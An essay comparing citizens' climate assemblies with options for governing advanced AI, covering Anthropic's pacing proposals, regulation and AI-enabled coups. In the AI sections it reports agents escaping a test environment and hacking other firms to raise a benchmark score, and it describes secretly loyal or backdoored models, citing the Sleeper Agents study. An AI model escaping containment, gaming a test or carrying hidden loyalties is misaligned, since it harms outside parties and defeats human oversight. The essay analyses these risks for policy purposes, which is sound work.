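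Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but disputes the explanation. Teams she chose to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She attributes the random teams' success to randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve a search.

Other researchers have defended the simulation, and Romaniega says Thompson's critics went unanswered until his own paper. He extends her criticism to Landemore. The theorem assumes that everyone ranks the possible solutions the same way, and people who disagree about a carbon tax don't. He also proves a similar theorem, with assumptions he considers more realistic, in which ability beats diversity.

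A modest version of the claim still holds, which is that groups often need someone who notices what the others miss, like the Newfoundland fishers who saw the cod disappearing when the government's scientists did not. But even in the Ann and Bob example, nobody can reach the best solution without Ann. And Estlund points out that a ruling elite could listen to everyone and then vote alone, so the benefits of discussion don't by themselves show that everyone should have a vote. The best reason to give people a vote may be that rulers can ignore advice much more easily than an election result.

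### Cremer and Kemp's case for democratic control

Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for putting decisions about catastrophic risk under democratic control. The future of humanity belongs to everyone, so anyone who wants to exclude some people's views needs a compelling argument. Democratic procedures should also make fewer mistakes in the long run, for the reasons Landemore gives. And ordinary people can stop extreme measures, since they are very unlikely to accept, say, sacrificing a billion living people to improve a distant civilisation's prospects by a tiny amount. Cremer and Kemp propose that citizens' assemblies deliberate on policies meant to reduce these risks, and that the wider public approve the policies before they take effect.

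The last reason is the most important one here, because it doesn't depend on the disputed theorem. Cremer and Kemp support it with evidence that democracies prevent famines and fight fewer wars, and that the public is reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The evidence on nuclear weapons is weaker than they suggest. In a 2017 study by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, most Americans approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians if it would save 20,000 American soldiers from dying in an invasion. The public may be a good check on measures that endanger itself, but a much worse one when the danger is to foreigners.

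Caution can also do harm. Cremer and Kemp cite the common complaint that citizens are too afraid of nuclear power and genetically modified crops as evidence that the public takes risks seriously. But Germany closed its nuclear power stations between 2011 and 2023, largely because of public opposition, and burned more coal than it otherwise would have.

Their paper set off a long online argument among effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good and fund much of the research on these risks. One critic said that consensus and other democratic methods might suit governing but would be disastrous for deciding what to fund. The critic argued that donors who look for neglected causes have to back ideas that most people haven't heard of or find strange, knowing that most of these ideas will fail. Another critic expected that a global assembly would sharply cut spending on AI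 safety and on protection against engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

A defender of the paper answered that this assumes the current spending is right, which is what Cremer and Kemp question. If the case for an unusual cause is strong, its supporters should be able to persuade a random group of people who have time to listen. Persuading such a group is a good test of an argument, but a poor way to allocate every grant. The worry about neglected causes seems right for research, where a failed project mostly wastes the donor's money. It is much less convincing for something like releasing particles into the stratosphere, which imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it.

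### The French climate convention

Most of the evidence on what ordinary citizens decide comes from national and local assemblies. Brennan would expect little of them because he thinks political deliberation tends to make people more biased and mean, according to Georgetown University's summary of his book *Against Democracy*. But unlike party activists arguing with each other, assembly members hear from experts, and facilitators try to stop a few people from dominating.

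After the yellow vest protests, France held the most ambitious climate assembly. A polling company dialled random telephone numbers and selected 150 people who matched the population by sex, age, education, occupation, region and type of area. They met for seven long weekends from October 2019 to June 2020 and were paid about as much per day as jurors. The government asked them how to cut France's emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". President Macron promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or put them into effect directly.

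The members made 149 proposals, including requiring owners to renovate the least efficient buildings, banning domestic flights where a train could make the trip in under four hours, restricting advertising for polluting products, and making ecocide (severe destruction of the environment) a crime. But they rejected a proposal to shorten the working week to 28 hours.

Macron immediately turned down three proposals, including a 110 km/h speed limit on motorways and a 4% tax on large dividends. Parliament passed a climate law in July 2021 that weakened many of the others. The law banned flights only where the train takes less than two and a half hours, which affected a few routes. It gradually banned landlords from renting out the least efficient homes instead of requiring owners to renovate.

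Counts of how many proposals succeeded differ widely. The environmental news site Reporterre calculated in March 2021, while the law was still going through parliament, that the government had adopted 10% of the proposals unchanged, weakened 37% and rejected 53%. The government claimed to have carried out about 100, at least in part. Both can be roughly true, because the government could count a weakened proposal as a partial success. When the members met again in February 2021, they rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average.

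Jonas Lage and colleagues (2023) compared the recommendations of European climate assemblies with governments' official energy and climate plans, and found that these assemblies, too, called for far more regulation. This fits the claim that ordinary people will accept strong measures once they have studied the problem. But people who agree to spend several weekends discussing the climate may care about it more than those who decline, even if the two groups match in age and education.

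### Ireland's assembly and a permanent one in Belgium

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018 had 99 members and a judge as its chair. It is best known for its work on abortion, which the constitution then banned in nearly all cases. After five weekends, 64% of members voted to allow abortion for any reason. In the May 2018 referendum that followed, 66% of voters chose to remove the ban. The result suggests that the members' views had not moved far from the public's, and politicians who had avoided the subject for years could see that reform was possible.

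The same assembly spent only two weekends on climate change. It made 13 recommendations, each with at least 80% support, including higher carbon taxes and a tax on greenhouse gases from farming. A special parliamentary committee then studied them. Parliament later wrote yearly carbon tax increases into law and passed a stronger climate act in 2021, but governments did not adopt the tax on farm emissions. The Green Party had joined the governing coalition in 2020, so the assembly deserves only part of the credit.

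An assembly's support for a change doesn't guarantee that the public will support it. Another Irish assembly recommended changing what the constitution says about families and about women's duties in the home. The government put its own versions to referendums in March 2024, and voters rejected them, with 68% and 74% voting no. Some opponents disliked the government's wording, which differed from the assembly's.

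These assemblies broke up after reporting, which made it easier for governments to ignore them. The German-speaking region of Belgium, with fewer than 80,000 people, has had a permanent system since 2019. A council of 24 citizens, chosen by lot from people who have served on earlier assemblies, decides which subjects new assemblies will discuss. Each assembly has up to 50 members. The regional parliament must discuss the recommendations with the assembly's members and give reasons for rejecting any, and the council monitors what happens afterwards. This is a better design than the French one, because the promise to respond doesn't depend on one president's goodwill. But its early assemblies dealt with subjects such as nursing care and housing in a small region, so they are weak evidence about how such an assembly would handle a global danger.

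### Assemblies with the power to decide

Mittiga wants to go further than any of these governments. He proposes climate assemblies, ideally chosen by lot, whose decisions would be legally binding. He argues that fossil-fuel companies and other polluters have captured elected governments, and that mass protest may be needed to make those governments act or give up authority to the assemblies. In *The Democracy Manifesto* (2022), Waxman and McCulloch propose eventually replacing elections altogether with bodies chosen by lot. They note that the assemblies tried so far have been only advisory.

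Mittiga expects some people to call his assemblies authoritarian, especially when they restrict property or privileges that the powerful regard as rights. An assembly might close a profitable mine or limit flights, and the people affected could not vote its members out. If 150 people can make binding law and no parliament or court can overrule them, they hold concentrated power, even though they are not an elite by Landemore's definition. They would go home after a year or so, which limits what they could do for themselves but also means they would not have to face voters if their decisions turned out badly.

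The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a deeper objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Assembly members resemble the public when they arrive, but then they learn and change their minds, as they are meant to. By the time they vote, their opinions may differ a lot from the public's. If their decisions are binding, everyone else has to defer blindly to people they didn't choose and whose reasons they haven't heard. Sharing an age group or occupation with some members helps little, because those members may have voted on both sides.

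For example, about 60% of the French convention's members voted for the speed limit, but a poll at the time found that about three quarters of the public opposed it. Louis-Gaëtan Giraudet and colleagues (2022), who observed the convention, concluded that it created consensus among its members but won little support from the wider public. If its decisions had been binding, France might have had another revolt like the one over fuel tax.

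Defenders of assemblies can point out that people defer to parliaments all the time, usually without following the debates, but voters choose their representatives and can replace them. A referendum on an assembly's proposals, as in Ireland, answers most of Lafont's objection, because the public has to be persuaded and not just informed. It also brings back the risk that voters will refuse, which Mittiga wanted to avoid. A middle course would be to let an assembly force parliament to vote on a proposal by a fixed date. Leaders could still reject an unwelcome proposal, but they could not ignore it, and they would have to answer for rejecting it.

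### Who sets the agenda and picks the experts

Whoever organises an assembly can influence its conclusions without telling anyone how to vote. The French government chose the 40% target, and the organisers divided the work into housing, transport, food, consumption, and work and production. Electricity supply was not one of the themes, so the members barely discussed nuclear power, which produces most of France's electricity. They also avoided the carbon tax, the measure that had started the protests. Laurence Tubiana, who co-chaired the organising committee, had helped negotiate the Paris Agreement and led a foundation that campaigns for climate action.

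Giraudet and colleagues found that the organisers and experts contributed a good deal to the proposals but left the members free to choose. That might not be true of a convention organised by a government that wanted a particular answer. Selection can also go wrong. In 2018 the Irish organisers removed seven replacement members after discovering that a recruiter had found them through personal contacts instead of approaching strangers.

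The experts matter most, because members who start with little knowledge depend heavily on what they hear first. If every speaker shares the same mistaken assumption, 150 independent-minded people will probably adopt it, like the voters who all follow the same news. It would help to let members call their own witnesses and to have opponents of a policy choose some of the speakers. The Belgian council's power over the agenda is also a useful safeguard, though its members learned about politics from earlier organisers.

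To test how much the choice of experts matters, a government could run two assemblies on the same question and let a different organisation choose the speakers for each. If both reached similar conclusions, the public would have more reason to trust those conclusions. The French convention cost more than €5 million, but a second assembly would still be cheap compared with a bad decision about something like solar geoengineering.

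## Who should hold authority over advanced AI

The people warning about AI are often the people building it, whereas most warnings about climate change came from people who weren't causing it. The heads of the leading AI companies say their products could do catastrophic harm, and they keep building them. If they are right, the public depends on people who are knowingly creating the danger. If they are exaggerating, the public can't count on them to be honest about risk. Either way, it seems unwise to leave the decisions to them alone, but every other candidate for that authority has problems too.

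### The builders ask for a slower race

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies. They did this to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause training new models.

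A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They did not ask for a slowdown yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as a way to slow down if it ever becomes necessary. OpenAI endorsed the letter and said that such a need may come "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

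Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, thought the time for a slowdown had already come. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors (recursive self-improvement), and the OpenAI incident showed what a group of badly controlled agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

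The White House responded with a voluntary accord, which six AI firms signed on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering whether to make the accord binding. But by early December there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

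On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for frontier models, the most capable ones. It would have five parts:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release, internal use or training.
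3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access an employee has.
4. A speed limit stops AI from improving itself without human involvement. One version is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Amodei opposes a general pause. He thinks it would be unworkable, would give up great benefits and might let authoritarian countries build advanced AI first. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and individual states to be free to pass stricter laws.

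### How much time the delays would buy

Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law. It delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones.

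Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September plan to slowing to 50 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he revised the slower speed to 85 km/h.

He assumes, for the sake of argument, that there will be six more generations of models between the start of full self-improvement and extremely powerful AI. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait for each generation would then add 12 weeks in total, while a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By his own standard, the law he proposes might provide enough time, but Anthropic's voluntary wait would not.

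Even these figures are probably too high, because researchers can keep working with older models during the wait. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) models the six-week training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The delays are short partly because of free riding. A company that waits alone bears the whole disadvantage of waiting, while everyone shares the safety. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei admitting that a single company acting unsafely could endanger the public even if all the others behaved safely. The companies can't easily solve this by agreement, because competitors who jointly hold back a product may break antitrust law. Someone with authority over all of them could remove both obstacles, which is one of the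 stronger arguments for such authority.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety announced that it had joined what it called a rare coalition against the company (*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). According to *The MisAnthropic Statement*, Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". The statement also accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement gathered over 1,000 signatures within a week, and that the share sale raised more than $81 billion and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion.

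The signers disagree about what should happen instead. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, names Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, as a signer who wants AI to advance faster. The founder of PauseAI, which campaigns to stop AI's advance, also signed. Some signers run AI companies.

Much of the accusation is hard to deny. Amodei himself writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous, which the statement's organisers cite. But "not a safe AI company" could mean that Anthropic is less safe than its rivals or that no company racing to build such systems is safe. The second claim is much easier to defend, and the statement includes no comparison with other companies to support the first.

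Amodei's defence is that a careful company at the front can start a "race to the top". He asks recruits who were attracted by one of Anthropic's safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic also spurs its rivals to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He thinks this is a bad trade-off if even the best safety practices that result are inadequate.

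In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but observes that his company is winning the race he complains about. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a summary of the same argument, points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its motives than its requests. Asking for a law that the president may well veto is a small sacrifice, and a six-week delay is a larger one. The largest sacrifice Amodei has proposed is giving the government power to block his own company's training, but nobody will know how he would respond to that power unless the government gets it.

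### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means bending public rules to serve a private interest. He argues that big laboratories can afford the fixed costs of complying but small firms can't, especially those that make many small custom models.

The economic argument is sound, because if testing and audits cost $50 million a year, a company worth over a trillion dollars would hardly notice, but most start-ups would close. Whether this applies to Amodei's plan depends on which developers the law covers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, and Congress could set a similar threshold. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about small models, which people can download and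 strip of their safeguards, so exempting them would carry risks.

Sacks thinks safety is up to the developers and that the fears are "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Leaving safety to developers fits poorly with the charge that the big companies invented a danger to shut out competitors. If they are that cynical, it seems unwise to put them in charge of safety.

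### The case for a few closely supervised developers

Some people would accept or even prefer a small group of developers if the government supervised it closely. The simplest reason is that a race is easier to stop when there are fewer competitors. Three companies can watch each other and reach an agreement more easily than thirty can. In the climate games in Kunming, small groups succeeded far more often than large ones.

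Security is another reason to concentrate AI development. The most valuable part of an AI system is its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and a thief who copies them has the whole model. Suppose each of five developers has a 4% chance per year of losing a dangerous model to thieves. The chance that at least one of them loses a model is then about 18% per year. If the five merged and foreign spies all targeted the merged developer, its risk might triple to 12% and still be lower than the combined 18%.

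A small group could also limit misuse. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse a customer who asks for help with a pathogen, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. If AI is anything like Bostrom's black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, everyone's safety may depend on the least careful supplier.

But all of this depends on the supervisors. Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent for placing evaluators inside companies, but American regulators had examiners inside the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis and still failed to prevent it. Karpf argues that bank regulators have an effect because serious government penalties back them up, which Amodei's voluntary arrangement lacked in September. Amodei's November plan partly answers this objection because it would let the government block a model.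 Closer supervision at home also does little about foreign developers, and Chinese companies already release capable models for free.

### How AI could help a small group seize power

The strongest objection is that a small group with the best AI could itself become the danger. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought.

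Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and any of them could refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law, but many of the soldiers he sent to parliament acted slowly and reluctantly. Lawmakers got inside and voted within hours to end martial law. If AI systems could do most of the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

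Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or company could openly build a workforce of AI systems that obey only them. Someone could give an AI system a secret loyalty to them, so that it behaves normally until it has a chance to help them. A few insiders could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

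An AI model could plausibly be trained to have secret loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The researchers planted it themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often anyone would do this, but it suggests that ordinary testing could miss such behaviour.

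VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models are too dangerous to release. Holding these models back keeps them from criminals, but also from anyone who might need to resist the companies. Davidson and his co-authors propose sharing such capabilities with several independent groups under supervision, auditing systems for hidden loyalties, and training AI to refuse to help with a coup. A law-abiding AI might be a better safeguard against a coup than a soldier, since it would not fear for its career, but a flaw in it would affect every copy at once.

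This is all a forecast, since no one has used AI to take over a country and armies still consist mostly of people. But the possibility matters because it threatens removability, the condition that protects the public if the others fail. A government might license a company whose leaders it can easily dismiss today, then find it can't dismiss them once they have such a system.

### One project or several

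In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the most concentrated option, merging Western efforts into a single project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They expect that a merger would reduce racing among Western companies but make power much more concentrated. They find the effects on racing with China and on security unclear, and lean against a single project, mainly because it would concentrate power.

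| What changes | One project | Several projects |
|---|---|---|
| Racing at home | Ends | Continues unless the law limits it |
| Racing with China | A larger lead might allow more caution, or frighten China into racing harder | A smaller lead leaves less time for caution |
| Theft | Fewer sites to guard, but every spy targets them | More sites, though the government can set security rules for all |
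| Misuse by customers | One supplier decides whom to refuse | The least careful supplier sets the limit |
| Seizure of power | No domestic rival has comparable AI | Rivals can resist if none is far ahead |

More projects also mean more people who might try to seize power. Suppose each project's head independently has a 10% chance of trying, and that if there were only one project, its head would always succeed. With five projects, the chance that at least one head tries rises to about 41%. Five projects are then safer than one only if the other projects, the courts and the army would together stop more than about three quarters of such attempts.

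Four rivals with AI nearly as good might manage that, but they probably couldn't if one company were far ahead. The gap between the projects may therefore matter more than their number. Recursive self-improvement could widen the gap quickly, since the company with the best model also gets the best help building the next one. Even people who aren't worried about losing control of AI have a reason to support a speed limit, as long as the limit applies to the leader. A limit that held back everyone except a secret government project would make the problem worse.

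### Testing the candidates

None of the plausible candidates does well on all four conditions of trustworthiness: competence, matching interests, honesty about risk and removability.

| Candidate | Competence | Matching interests | Honesty about risk | Removability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Highest on the technology | Weak while racing pays | Mixed | Weak |
| National governments | Uneven | Partial, since each wants its own country ahead | Poor in recent US practice | Good where elections and courts work |
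| An international body | Little so far | Broadest in principle | Untested | Weak for citizens, stronger for states |
| Courts | Good with evidence, weaker on technology | Fairly independent | Good, since judges publish reasons | Judges are hard to remove, but others can overturn rulings |
| The public | Low at first, better after study | Good for today's citizens | Little reason to hide anything | Does not apply to voters; assemblies disband |

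Companies understand the systems best, but OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was responsible for them, though it did disclose the incident. The companies' weakest point is the difficulty of removing their leaders. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but not enough support to make the dismissal last.

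The US government has already used considerable power over AI, in a confusing way. In June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly did not require a licence. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again by 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of a model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

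This was fast, as supporters of strong executive power want, but outsiders can't tell whether officials stopped the right models for the right reasons. Amodei asks for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", and the summer's events are a good argument for one. They also cast doubt on the idea that Washington has done nothing, since the administration has left companies to police themselves under the accord while keeping the power to overrule them in private.

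The EU has made its powers over AI providers public. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Like the carbon border charge, these powers reach foreign companies because they want to sell in Europe.

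The EU's law may not cover the most dangerous stage, though. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, not while serving customers, and some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption excludes such testing. The Commission may soon find out whether they are right, since Reuters relayed a report in December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei's plan is broader than European law on this point because it would cover training and internal use as well as release.

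No international body has comparable powers. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

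The Paris Call went ahead without signatures from Google, Meta, or the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, could not take effect until most of the big users of ozone-depleting chemicals had joined. Google and Meta did sign the White House accord, so they seem willing to make voluntary promises, at least to the government most able to hurt them. The United States and China have also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. This is a smaller step, but it may prove more useful, and it requires neither country to give up any power.

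Courts could act without a new law. In November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). This is a clever use of the leaders' warnings, but if the suit succeeds, executives may stop giving them. Lawsuits for damages would deter companies less than they should, because no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

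### What the public wants

Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. This suggests general support for a slowdown, just as most people in the 125-country climate survey wanted their governments to do more. The poll does not establish who should slow AI down, or whether people would still want this if it meant waiting longer for new medicines. It also found that 21% had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterm elections, so some people are coming to rely on these systems for their own political decisions.

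The Pew Research Center asked about authority more directly in *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a survey of 25 countries in early 2025. It also asked how people felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned and 42% felt both equally.

Pew also asked whether people trusted different governments to regulate the use of AI effectively. A median of 55% trusted their own country, 53% the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. Trust in one's own country ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece, where trust in government is generally low. Americans were about evenly divided over their own government. These answers predate the events of 2026 and probably reflect feelings about each government more than knowledge of its AI policy. Still, they suggest that a regime run by the United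 States or China would start with little trust abroad, though those two countries have most of the computing power.

Ordinary citizens have influenced a few decisions about AI. In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 people to discuss online fraud, including scam advertisements that used AI to imitate celebrities. The group supported requiring platforms to verify who pays for advertisements, and in July parliament passed a law that does so. The ministry already wanted to act, so the discussion may have affected the law's details and the support for it more than whether there was a law at all.

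Companies have also tried consultation. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. It later added a principle to a commercial model based on their answers, about respecting disabled people's rights. The public's role was advisory, since the company decided whether to use the result. Nobody has let citizens decide how fast to develop frontier AI. A citizens' assembly might judge acceptable risk reasonably well, but it would depend heavily on its speakers, many of whom would be current or former employees of the companies.

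### Where the climate comparison breaks down

Advanced AI most resembles climate change in its incentives. Companies and countries each gain by continuing while others hold back, future people have no vote, and firms with much to lose know more than their regulators. In both cases, a penalty that applies to everyone would help those who want to slow down.

Advanced AI is easier to supervise than fossil fuel use because only a handful of companies train frontier models, using large data centres that are hard to hide, while billions of people burn fossil fuels. An AI agreement therefore needs fewer members than a climate club. But fewer absences could make it fail, since one careless developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

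Experts also disagree far more about AI than about climate change. Climate scientists had settled the main question of cause by the early 2000s. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly terrible outcome at 5%, but between 38% and 51% put it at 10% or more, depending on how the question was worded. These figures are judgements, and they predate most of the evidence now in dispute. Many of the best-informed people also work for AI companies, so a government that relies on expert advice may be adopting the industry's views. The disagreement strengthens the case for measures that make sense whoever is right, such as reporting incidents and protecting models from theft, and weakens the case for anything as drastic as a single world project.

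The best argument for stronger authority over AI is that some decisions may have to be made quickly. Parliaments have had decades to pass climate laws. Amodei was worried about the next 6 to 12 months, and Congress passed nothing in the eleven weeks after he said so. A regulator who finds a model dangerous may have to stop it within days, but that requires only the power to halt a particular training run or release, with a court reviewing the decision soon afterwards. Decisions about which companies may build AI, who profits from it and whether to merge the companies into one project would take longer to undo, and none of them has to be made in a week.
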